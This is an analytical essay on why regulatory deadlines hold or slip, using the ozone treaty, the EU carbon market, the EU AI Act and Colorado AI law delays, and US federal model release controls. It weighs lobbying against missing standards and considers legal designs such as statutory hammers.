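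Governments then made the deadlines earlier. In London in 1990, they agreed to end the use of CFCs completely by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they changed the date to 1 January 1996 and added a 75 percent cut by the start of 1994, according to BuildingGreen's *Faster CFC Phase-out*. Industrial countries largely met the 1996 deadline, apart from small exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010, and Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes a fund to help them pay for the change.

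The treaty therefore combined a timetable with periodic renegotiation. It set firm dates, but from 1990 it also required governments to reassess them at least every four years using scientific, technical and economic evidence. Two-thirds of the member countries could change the dates for chemicals already covered if they accounted for enough of the world's consumption, and the change bound every member without new ratification. In this case, repeated review led to much stricter requirements than the original agreement. Carlson and Burtraw argue in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act* that climate policy needs to be both durable and adaptable, and the ozone treaty is one of the few policies that have clearly been both.

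The evidence of damage was also unusually strong. Researchers had reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In March 1988 an expert panel announced that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Regulators may never have a comparable measurement for AI before a serious accident, and safety test results are much more open to dispute.

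DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had about a quarter of the world market in the late 1970s. It had identified a substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. The company stopped most of its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked less likely, and started again in 1986, when an international agreement seemed probable. Around the time of the Montreal agreement, it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives.

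But DuPont committed to phasing out CFCs before its substitutes for refrigeration were ready. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, three US senators asked the company to stop making CFCs in early 1988 and its chairman refused, but three weeks later, after the expert panel's announcement, it said it would stop as substitutes became available. DuPont still had to test whether the alternatives were toxic and build factories, and it hoped to have those for refrigeration within five years, according to Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Its own analysis had concluded that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the Montreal cuts, even if governments sped them up.

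Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's economic interests helped to shape the treaty. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and regulation would create a market for newer, more expensive chemicals that few companies could make. In 1988 the head of DuPont's CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market out there", meaning pounds in weight. An international agreement was especially useful to DuPont because American rules alone would have let foreign producers keep selling cheap CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe also give weight to the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation, so profit was only part of the explanation.

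Falkner (2005) argues that the original treaty was only a partial solution, and that business played a key part in making it effective between 1988 and 1995. Industries that used CFCs became more important in that period because the phase-out depended on their adopting substitutes. Once a refrigerator maker had redesigned its products, it had little reason to want CFCs back.

The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. This stopped companies from avoiding the rules by moving production abroad, and gave outsiders a reason to sign. A similar rule might restrict the sale of chips or cloud computing to countries that host AI developers outside a safety agreement, although copied model weights are harder to detect than a CFC factory.

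This success should make critics of capture uneasy, because the largest incumbent helped bring about strict rules that its smaller rivals would have found harder to meet. That is very close to what Stigler described. Producers also got a long transition for HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to ozone than CFCs. The Copenhagen amendment allowed industrial countries until 2030 to finish phasing them out. HFC-134a turned out to be a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments had to amend the treaty again to reduce the use of HFCs. Still, the public got an early end to CFCs, which was what it most needed, so this would not count as capture by Wei and colleagues' definition.

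### A cap that falls every year

The EU's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, caps the total emissions of power stations, heavy industry, shipping and some flights by limiting the number of allowances issued each year. Companies need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit and can trade allowances with each other.

Since 2013, the EU's emissions cap has fallen each year by a fixed amount, set in law as a percentage of the average number of allowances issued annually between 2008 and 2012. A rate of 1.74 percent meant about 38 million fewer allowances a year and lowered the cap from 2,084 million tonnes in 2013 to 1,816 million in 2020, according to ICAP's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. Because the percentage applies to the 2008 to 2012 average and not to the current cap, the same yearly cut removes a growing share of the remaining allowances.

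| Years | Yearly reduction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2020 | 1.74% | Completed |
| 2021 to 2023 | 2.2% | Completed |
| 2024 to 2027 | 4.3%, plus extra cuts of 90 million allowances in 2024 and 27 million in 2026 | Under way |
| From 2028 | 4.4%, with no end date | In law |
| 2031 to 2035 | 3.7% | Commission's proposal, July 2026 |
| 2036 to 2040 | 1.7% | Commission's proposal, July 2026 |

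The scheduled cuts to the emissions cap in the EU Emissions Trading System have happened on time, and legislators have twice increased later ones. The European Commission (2025) reported that the system had helped halve emissions from electricity, heat and industry since 2005, and that a 62 percent cut by 2030 was within reach.

For many years, however, the cap was easy to keep because it required little of companies. A recession after 2008 reduced emissions more than the cap did, and by 2013 companies had built up about 2 billion spare allowances. The EU later set up a reserve that takes surplus allowances off the market, and it has cancelled more than 3 billion of them since 2023, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports. As the price of allowances rose, opposition grew.

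Governments also reduced the cost to industry by giving away some allowances. Since 2013 the system has raised more than 270 billion euros from selling allowances, while companies have received others worth about 255 billion euros for free, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). Because the free allowances changed only who paid for the cap, legislators could make concessions to industry without letting total emissions rise. AI requirements rarely offer such an easy way to help companies without weakening the rule, though a government could perhaps pay for part of the testing.

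### The 2026 review

Under the current law, the cap would reach zero around 2039 or 2040. In July 2026 the Commission proposed to slow the decline after 2030, so that companies could still receive new allowances in the 2040s. It also wanted to extend free allowances for industries such as steel and cement from 2034 to 2038.

The Commission argues mainly that legislators chose the current rate to meet the EU's 2030 target, and that continuing it would go further than the 2040 target requires. This is a reasonable point about what legislators intended, but companies had been told for years how the cap would tighten if nobody intervened, and some had invested accordingly. Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026) reports Spain's warning that a weaker system would punish industries that had invested early.

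Governments as well as companies pressed for relief. In March, ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, sent a letter calling the EU carbon market an "existential risk" for key industries (Dwyer, *Q&A*, 2026). Italy had earlier asked the EU to suspend it. Spain, the Netherlands and five others urged the Commission not to gut it. The European Environmental Bureau's *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* (2026) describes a split between companies investing in cleaner production and others that want to avoid it, though the Bureau is a campaign group with an interest in presenting the opposition this way.

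WWF, the conservation group, estimates that the proposal would allow an extra 2 billion tonnes of emissions, while Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament, estimates about 1.4 billion. The lower figure can be reproduced from the proposed factors, which are 0.7 percentage points below the current one for five years and 2.7 points below it for the next five. The resulting yearly differences in the cap add up to 68.5 percent of the reference value by 2040. With a reference value of roughly 2 billion allowances, that is about 1.4 billion tonnes. WWF's figure may also count other parts of the proposal, or the years after 2040.

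The European Parliament's negotiators agreed on a compromise on 2 December. The emissions cap would fall faster than the Commission proposed, but industry would get 225 million more free allowances and milder conditions for receiving them, according to Energi og Klima's *Ny fase i forhandlingene om klimakvoter*. Sixty members of the European People's Party, the centre-right group whose negotiator led the talks, rejected the deal as a threat to competitiveness. The environment committee plans to vote on 7 December, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Nya klimatministerns tvärvändning*. National governments are still negotiating their own position and will then have to reach an agreement with Parliament.

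The cap has held so far, but its future path is in doubt. Opponents have not persuaded the Commission to suspend the system or change the yearly cuts before 2030, and the remaining argument is about how fast the cap should fall in the 2030s. They have had to fight for every concession because the current law would keep lowering the cap if negotiations failed, whereas under a review like California's they could have waited.

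The timetable for a related EU scheme, which covers road fuel and heating, has held less well. Governments postponed its start from 2027 to 2028, and in July ten countries asked the Commission to reconsider it. Households will feel its cost much more directly. A new scheme may also be easier to postpone than one already running, because it has no record of working and no companies have already paid to comply with it.

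### What the four timetables have in common

| | Car emissions | Medicare fees | Ozone treaty | EU carbon cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had prepared | Honda, for two of the three pollutants | Nobody, since a doctor could not prepare alone | DuPont had patents but not yet factories | Some companies had invested, and many held spare allowances |
| What happened if nobody acted | The limits applied | Fees fell | The cuts applied | The cap fell |
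| Who could grant a delay | The EPA for a year, or Congress | Congress | A large majority of member countries | The European Parliament and national governments together |
| Result | Two limits five and six years late, the third 18 years late | Congress overrode it 17 times, then repealed it | Complete phase-out by 1996, when the original plan was to halve use by 1998 | On time so far, with a slower path proposed after 2030 |

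In all four cases the strict step applied by default, so the default can't explain why two timetables held and two did not. It probably did affect how much opponents had to do. Congress passed 17 laws to stop the Medicare cuts, and would have needed none if the formula had been only a recommendation.

A popular explanation, that timetables hold when some companies profit from them, fits only some of the cases. DuPont stood to gain from an end to CFCs, and the treaty held. Congress repealed the formula for doctors' fees, and no group of doctors had gained from lower fees. But Honda and the companies that made catalytic converters stood to gain from the 1975 limits, which slipped anyway. One could add that the winners must be large enough to supply the market and influential at home, which DuPont was and Honda wasn't. That is plausible, but the condition was added after the results were known.

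The EU emissions cap fits this pattern only partly. Companies with low emissions gain from a strict cap, as do holders of spare allowances, which would lose value under a looser one. National governments also receive about three-quarters of the revenue from selling allowances, which gives finance ministries a stake in the system. Yet several of these governments have been among its loudest critics.

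Cause and effect may also run the other way, with a credible timetable helping to create the companies that profit from it. This happens if companies invest because they believe the deadline will hold, as in Biais and Landier's model. DuPont, for example, dropped its research on substitutes when it expected little regulation and resumed it when it expected more.

Other explanations fit the four cases about equally well. Loosening either of the timetables that held required agreement among several governments, whereas Congress could change the other two by itself. Technical difficulty could also account for much of the pattern. Substitutes for CFCs already existed in laboratories, and European power companies could switch from coal to gas or wind. American carmakers had to develop new equipment for millions of vehicles, and doctors had no way to comply. Four cases are too few to tell which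 of at least three explanations accounts for the pattern. They also can't show how often deadlines hold, because they are two famous examples of each kind rather than a representative sample.

The car limits suggest how to make a delay less harmful. When Ruckelshaus gave the carmakers another year, he still required more than half of the improvement on the original date, so companies had to install the new technology and learn how to use it. A government that cannot enforce an AI requirement on time could likewise enforce the part that developers can already meet. For example, if no developer can yet protect its model weights from the most capable states, the law could require protection against criminal groups on the original date and postpone only the requirement to protect against those states.

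If profit helps deadlines hold, legislators who want a lasting AI timetable might look for a developer in DuPont's position, one that already has a safety technology its rivals would have to buy or imitate. But that developer would have a strong interest in having the law require its own method, even if another were safer or cheaper. The deadline might then hold because the developer had influenced the requirement.

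## What happened to the dates set in AI laws

Few AI laws are old enough for their dates to have arrived. The EU and Colorado both set dates in 2024, and both changed them before the most demanding duties took effect. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems by a year or more and kept most of their content, while Colorado postponed its law once and then repealed it. The US federal government has set no dates, and since June 2026 it has dealt with developers one model at a time.

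### The standards that did not arrive

Under the AI Act, the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, which gave companies two years to prepare. The rules on AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, were due to apply a year later, on 2 August 2027.

The Act describes its requirements for data quality, human oversight and robustness in fairly general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a company following these standards complies, so a company without a standard has to work out for itself what will satisfy a regulator.

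The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others. If the EU had kept its original date, the rules would have applied for about two months before any standard existed.

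Governments were late as well. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites delays in appointing the national authorities that enforce the rules and the bodies that assess products. The Commission was also still preparing its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, less than nine months before the rules were due to apply.

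In the preparation game described earlier, companies decide whether to be ready. Here, standards bodies, governments and the Commission had to do much of the preparation that would make compliance possible. The timetable put pressure on companies but very little on these organisations, which faced no fines for being late. A company could still have prepared before the standard appeared, but it risked having to redo the work afterwards.

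### From a floating date to a fixed one

In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act, but on 19 November the Commission proposed pausing the high-risk rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said this was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

The Commission wanted to tie the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other help, such as its own guidelines. Once it had formally decided that enough help existed, companies would have had six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve months for products. Without that decision, the rules would still have applied from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

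The proposal used a trigger, with a timetable as a backstop. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objects that the proposal left businesses with no firm date for the most demanding parts of the Act. The proposal was also vulnerable to capture, because companies' own experts sit on the committees that write European standards and could have delayed their employers' duties until the backstop by working slowly.

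The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. In May their negotiators chose fixed dates over the floating one in a provisional deal, described in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. A Parliament spokesperson told the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons that they hoped this would increase clarity and predictability.

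The negotiators fixed the dates at the Commission's backstops, which guaranteed companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed. This may have made little practical difference. The Commission could have applied the rules for stand-alone systems earlier only by declaring the support adequate before June 2027, and most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026.

The table compares the original Act and the Commission's plan with the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

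| Duty | Date in the 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after a Commission decision, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
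| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied. Everyone in the negotiations knew that if they failed to agree, the rules would be enforced without standards. Companies and most governments therefore needed a deal by the summer, which gave members of Parliament who disliked the delay some bargaining power.

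They seem to have used it. Besides the new ban and the shorter extension for marking content, they kept a public register that the Commission had wanted to shrink. A company that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules, even though the system is used in a high-risk field, must still enter it in an EU database, with fewer details than before. But these concessions put little burden on the companies that wanted the delay. The ban covers apps that undress people in photographs, which most makers of hiring or credit software had no plans to sell.

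The amendment also loosened some of the rules themselves. It moved machinery out of the main system for high-risk products, and the Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery by August 2028. It narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI meant only for convenience or better performance. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

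More changes may follow, because the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which high-risk requirements it can limit for products that other EU laws already regulate. These limits are not supposed to lower the overall level of protection. Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator, had warned that moving AI rules into industry-specific laws could amount to deregulation (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*).

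The EU therefore postponed the main dispute over high-risk systems and made some concessions. People who wanted lighter rules aren't satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the requirements excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, and concludes that the EU only gave itself more time. Companies that share this view have until December 2027 to ask for more concessions.

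Whether the new dates hold will depend partly on the standards. In the preamble to the amendment, the legislators call on the Commission to have the necessary support ready "in due time" to avoid further delays. But a preamble doesn't bind the Commission as an article would. If most of the standards are still missing in the summer of 2027, companies can repeat the argument that succeeded in 2026.

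### Systems that may never have to comply

The delay may be permanent for some systems because of the exemption described earlier for high-risk systems already on the market. The 2024 Act contained this exemption, and when legislators postponed the start of the rules, they also postponed the exemption's cut-off date.

They also made clear that it covers later units of the same type and model. EU product law normally applies to each individual item, so a manufacturer might otherwise have had to certify every lift controller it sold after the cut-off, even if it had sold identical ones for years. This makes sense for a factory in the middle of a production run, but it also means that one early sale can protect an unlimited number of later ones.

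Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave Soares the example of a hiring system. A system put on the market before 2 December 2027 may stay outside the Act indefinitely unless its maker substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this a loophole and warned that companies now have a reason to launch their riskiest systems before the deadline, because those carry the most obligations.

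The number of exempt systems depends on how fast the market grows. If launches stayed constant and designs lasted three years, the exempt group would stay the same size despite the delay, and the last exempt hiring system would disappear at the end of 2030 instead of in the summer of 2029. But if the number of new systems doubles every year, a 16-month delay makes the exempt group about two and a half times as large.

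Software changes more often than lifts do, which should limit the damage. A company that regularly replaces the model behind its hiring tool would probably struggle to argue that the tool's design hasn't changed. However, the amended article doesn't define a significant change, and the company will usually be the first to judge whether it has made one. The exemption could even discourage companies from making old systems fairer or more reliable, since redesigning a system may end its exemption.

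The exemption does not free earlier systems from the Act's bans, and it ends in 2030 for public authorities' systems. Legislators kept that deadline when they moved the other dates, so the public sector's extra time for stand-alone systems shrank from four years to two years and eight months.

The European Commission's proposal did not change which systems the Act covers or what it requires of them, so the Commission expected no effect on fundamental rights. But a rejected job applicant has less protection if the system that rejected her went on sale in 2027 and is now exempt.

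### Lobbying and the case for delay

The best evidence that companies influenced the new dates is their own written requests. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares these requests with the Commission's proposal. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, asked for a delay until at least 12 months after guidance, codes of practice or standards became available. DigitalEurope, another association, asked for at least 12 months after the standards. Meta wanted to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act.

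The Commission's floating date followed the same principle as the two associations' requests. It gave companies the full 12 months they had asked for on products, but half that for stand-alone systems. It also set final dates, which the requests did not include. Most standards were still unfinished in October 2026, so DigitalEurope's formula would probably have delayed the rules past December 2027, with no limit on how long. Companies got a long delay, and Meta didn't get its general pause.

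The two campaign groups also counted the Commission's meetings in 2025. Soares reports their finding that 69 percent were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. A later count by Corporate Europe Observatory, reported in The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026), covered only the 13 commissioners involved in the simplification programme. Those commissioners held 84 percent of their meetings with business groups and 7.8 percent with non-governmental organisations. Valdis Dombrovskis, who leads on simplification, held 182 of his 184 meetings with business.

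Technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. AI regulation was often on the agenda. The industry's annual lobbying budget in Brussels rose from 113 million euros in 2023 to 151 million.

These figures show who had access but not what that access achieved. Industry also dominated senior Commission members' meetings on AI in 2023, when the EU was negotiating the original, stricter Act. The counts for the two years cover different meetings, so they aren't strictly comparable, but business can clearly hold a large majority of meetings whether the resulting rules are stricter or looser.

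Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory described a Commission consultation, which the Commission called a "reality check", with 11 or 12 participants, all but one of them from industry. The organisers also held an electronic vote on which provisions were unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry. Given who attended and what they were asked, it is unsurprising that the session produced a list of burdens.

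The case that the old date couldn't be met is also strong, and it doesn't depend on trusting the companies, because the missed deadlines for standards are on record. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most* reports that Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer who is sceptical of calling the deal innovation-friendly, thinks the delay was inevitable because the August 2026 date was practically impossible to meet. Officials might have proposed waiting for the standards even if no one had lobbied them.

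But the lack of standards doesn't explain why the EU postponed everything at once. When the head of the EPA gave carmakers another year in 1973, he still made them meet interim limits on the original date. The EU set no interim requirements for high-risk systems. It even postponed duties that hardly depend on technical standards, such as keeping a system's logs or telling workers that their employer is using high-risk AI on them. It could have enforced those in August 2026 and postponed only the rest.

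The European Commission didn't examine such alternatives in an impact assessment. It argued that its amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. Within six months, Parliament and the Council chose a different option, fixed dates. The Commission did estimate that its whole package would save 297 to 433 million euros in administrative costs. That is only two to three years of the digital industry's lobbying budget, though that budget covers every digital law.

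Lobbying and missing standards probably both contributed to the delay. The missing standards made some delay very likely, and lobbying better explains how complete the delay was. Nobody can test this, because no similar law lacked its standards without also facing lobbying.

### Why the duties on general-purpose models kept their dates

The same Act set dates for developers of general-purpose models, including some of the companies that lobbied hardest. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later, both on schedule. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the 2026 amendment did not suspend or defer either.

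The simplest explanation is that these duties were already in force when the Commission proposed its delay, and postponing duties is only politically workable before they take effect. Developers had already written their documentation and set up their procedures, so suspending the duties would have looked like a repeal.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the duty to label deepfakes and mark AI-generated content had not yet taken effect either. It was due on the same day as the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, yet it took effect on time for new systems, and those already on the market got only four more months. Heidrich expects the rule on labelling text to have little practical effect, because it apparently covers only material that no human has reviewed. Legislators may find it easier to keep a date when complying takes little effort.

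Developers of general-purpose models also had guidance to follow before their duties began. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission hasn't yet requested harmonised standards for these models and points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Following the code doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would, but the code shows that the EU can produce workable guidance without waiting for the standards bodies.

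Writing one code for a small number of rich developers is much easier than writing standards for everything from toys to credit scoring. A single authority, the Commission's AI Office, supervises these developers, so nobody had to wait for 27 governments to appoint their own authorities. The amendment strengthened the AI Office, which can now inspect premises and impose fines when a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model.

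Critics argue instead that large developers didn't need a delay because they had already softened the rules. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found "structural advantages" for large technology companies in the drafting of the code. If so, the fight still took place, but before the date and over the content of the rules, where outsiders find it harder to follow. But the code is stricter than California's SB 53 in some respects, and Meta refused to sign it, so it can't have been exactly what the industry wanted.

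The next test is on 2 August 2027, when models that were on the market before August 2025 must also comply. Their exemption ends on a fixed day, unlike the one for high-risk systems. Most developers will have replaced these models by then, so they have little reason to fight the deadline.

### Colorado's law that never applied

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first broad American state law on high-risk AI. It covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Its main purpose was to prevent discrimination, not catastrophic accidents, but it is the clearest American example of an AI law with a date that companies wanted to move.

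Colorado's AI law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 with public reservations and urged legislators to improve it before that date. A company that read his statement then had good reason to doubt the date and to wait before spending money on compliance.

Colorado legislators tried to amend the state's AI law in the spring of 2025 and couldn't agree. In a special session that August, they changed only its effective date, to 30 June 2026, which gave them the whole regular session from January to May 2026 to try again. Federal pressure grew in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it he singled out Colorado's, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

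In May 2026, weeks before the new date, Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the main duties.

| Duty in the 2024 law | In the 2026 law |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | Removed |
| Run a risk-management programme for high-risk systems | Removed |
| Assess each system's impact every year | Removed |
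| Report discrimination that a company discovers to the attorney general | Removed |
| Tell people when a system plays a part in an important decision about them | Kept in a revised form |
| Explain an unfavourable decision, and allow correction of data and human review | Kept in a revised form |

The duties that disappeared required a company to look for problems in its own system and deal with them before anyone complained. What remains mostly helps individuals after a system has affected them. An applicant can still learn that software helped to reject her, but the employer no longer has to check whether the software rejects women more often than men. (Ordinary laws against discrimination continue to apply.)

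Supporters of the 2024 law therefore lost the fight over its central duties after agreeing to postpone it. The delay let opponents argue for a replacement while no company was yet complying. None had paid for a risk-management programme to meet a duty in force, so none had a reason to insist that its competitors do the same. The delay didn't decide the result, since legislators could have used the extra months to fix the law and keep it.

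Colorado and the EU both waited until shortly before the deadline to change their laws, and in both places the strict rules would have applied if legislators had failed to agree. Both moved their dates, but the EU kept most of the content while Colorado then dropped much of it. One possible reason is that the EU needed its national governments and Parliament to agree, while Colorado needed only one legislature and a governor who had disliked the law from the start. Colorado is also a small market that companies can threaten to avoid, and it was acting alone against the federal government. Two cases are too few to tell which of these mattered most.

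The new date is less than four weeks away. Colorado's next regular session begins in January, after the law takes effect, so only another special session could postpone it in advance. Legislators postponed the previous date that way, but they now have much less to postpone.

### Federal decisions without dates or criteria

The federal government has begun to control the release of some models without a timetable, a scheduled review or a published trigger. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly rejects any licensing requirement.

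On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

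This is an extreme form of periodic renegotiation, because the parties can negotiate over every model and nobody outside knows the terms. It is still strong, since the government took two leading models off the market for 19 days, something no dated requirement in the EU or Colorado has done. The government could act as soon as it saw a danger, without first passing a law or waiting for standards.

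It is very hard to judge whether the companies influenced these decisions. Anyone could compare the old date with the new one when the EU postponed its rules, but if the Commerce Department lets a model return after 19 days, outsiders can't tell whether the developer fixed a serious problem, made a persuasive technical case or promised something unrelated. A later official could accept weaker safeguards without breaking any public commitment.

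Developers can't prepare properly either, since they don't know what the government will ask for. This probably favours incumbents. A large developer can keep staff in Washington who know the officials and learn from each release what those officials expect, while a smaller company has to guess. But the uncertainty also exposes incumbents to the pressure McChesney described, in which politicians benefit from leaving a threat unresolved. The government can hold up a product worth billions of dollars without having to say in advance what would satisfy it.

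Under the federal approach, the fight over stricter requirements can start again with every important model instead of waiting for a known date, and the public may find out about it only if a model disappears from sale. The public also has no default protection. If officials lose interest or a new administration has other priorities, developers can release their models without anyone having to repeal a rule.

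## Can legal design make a timetable hard to undo?

Legislators who want their dates to last longer than those in the EU's and Colorado's AI laws can add provisions that discourage missing or moving a date. Governments have tried most of these provisions outside AI, with mixed results.

### A ban if the regulator is late

A hammer is a strict requirement that takes effect automatically if the regulator misses a deadline. The best-known American examples are in the 1984 amendments to the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the federal law on hazardous waste. Congress, frustrated by the EPA's slow progress under the original 1976 law, ordered the agency to decide how companies must treat each group of wastes before disposing of them in landfills or elsewhere on land. If the agency did not set a standard in time, companies generally could not dispose of that waste on land.

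This reversed companies' usual interest in delay. Companies that relied on landfills needed the EPA to finish its rule on time, because a ban would take effect if it didn't.

By April 1988, 66 of the 76 deadlines in the amendments had passed. The EPA had completed 3 of the 4 with hammers and 24 of the 62 without them, according to *New Approach Needed to Manage the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1988), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The fourth hammer concerned requests to exempt particular wastes. The EPA decided 147 of the 150 requests in time, and the wastes in the other three lost their temporary exemptions.

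This sample is too small to prove much. If hammers made no difference and the EPA had a 39 percent chance of completing any task, it would still have completed at least three of the four tasks with hammers about one time in six. Congress may also have attached hammers to the tasks it cared about most.

The later record is more convincing. The EPA had until 8 May 1990 to set standards for all the wastes regulated in 1984, and it issued the last of them that day. It had six months to set the same kind of standard for wastes it listed later, but no hammer applied. It missed those deadlines, and an environmental group sued. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* records that the agency then issued four sets of rules between 1991 and 1998. Sylvester (2024) prefers court enforcement of ordinary deadlines to hammers, but court enforcement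 was slow in this case.

Meeting the deadlines took staff away from work that had no deadlines. GAO found that about half of the country's 5,000 hazardous waste facilities might need cleaning up, but the EPA had set no goals for the cleanup, and it could take until 2025. The official in charge said the deadlines made it harder to respond to new priorities.

Congress had also restricted many wastes that posed little danger. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank that often criticises regulation, reports that landfilling of the affected wastes fell by as much as 75 percent between 1987 and 1993. But for one large group of wastes, the restrictions on surface disposal cost about $240 million per cancer case prevented. By the essay's own account, these estimates leave out damage to ecosystems and cheaper ways of complying that companies might find. Even so, a hammer can make a regulator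 act on time but doesn't ensure that the requirement is a good one.

### Hammers and lawsuits

In *Statutory Hammers*, Lipton (2026) recommends hammers for new laws on subjects such as AI, mainly because American companies now challenge so many rules in court. A company that persuades a judge to strike down an ordinary rule usually ends up with no rule to follow. If the law contains a hammer, the company must follow the strict default instead.

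Lipton compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation. For mortgages, Congress gave lenders strict duties to check that borrowers could repay. Many of these duties would apply automatically if a new consumer agency did not issue its own rules within 18 months. Any rules it issued had to take effect within a year, so lenders could not lobby for endless extensions. Lenders supplied detailed evidence, the agency adjusted its limits for small loans, and nobody sued. Industry groups later asked the Supreme Court to preserve the rules.

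Congress asked the Federal Reserve to keep the debit card fees that shops pay "reasonable and proportional" to costs, but set no default. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents and settled on 21 cents plus a small percentage. The rule was still in court in 2026.

The comparison supports hammers less clearly than Lipton suggests, because the debit card lawsuits came from retailers who wanted a lower cap. A strict default would have given them even more to gain from having the rule struck down. A hammer in an AI law might similarly encourage safety groups to sue over a weak testing rule. Supporters of strict rules may welcome such lawsuits, but the hammer would not reduce litigation.

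A regulator can defeat a hammer by issuing a weak rule on time, and a legislature can do so by suspending the penalty, as Congress repeatedly did with Medicare's fee cuts. The penalty has to be worse for companies than the rule they want to avoid, yet tolerable enough that legislators might let it take effect. For this reason, the 1984 law let the EPA postpone the ban on a waste for up to two years if the country had too few plants to treat it.

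### Britain's carbon budgets

The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 puts pressure on ministers instead of a regulator. It requires the government to set legal limits on the country's greenhouse gas emissions for successive five-year periods, more than eleven years before each period begins. Before setting one of these "carbon budgets", ministers must take advice from an independent body, the Climate Change Committee. They may reject the advice but must explain why.

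According to Carbon Brief, a climate news site, no government has set a budget against the committee's advice, and the country met the first three budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022. The seventh budget covers 2038 to 2042 and limits emissions to 535 million tonnes, which puts them 87 percent below their 1990 level in 2040, as the committee had recommended. CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reports that the House of Commons approved it on 24 June 2026 by 238 votes to 94.

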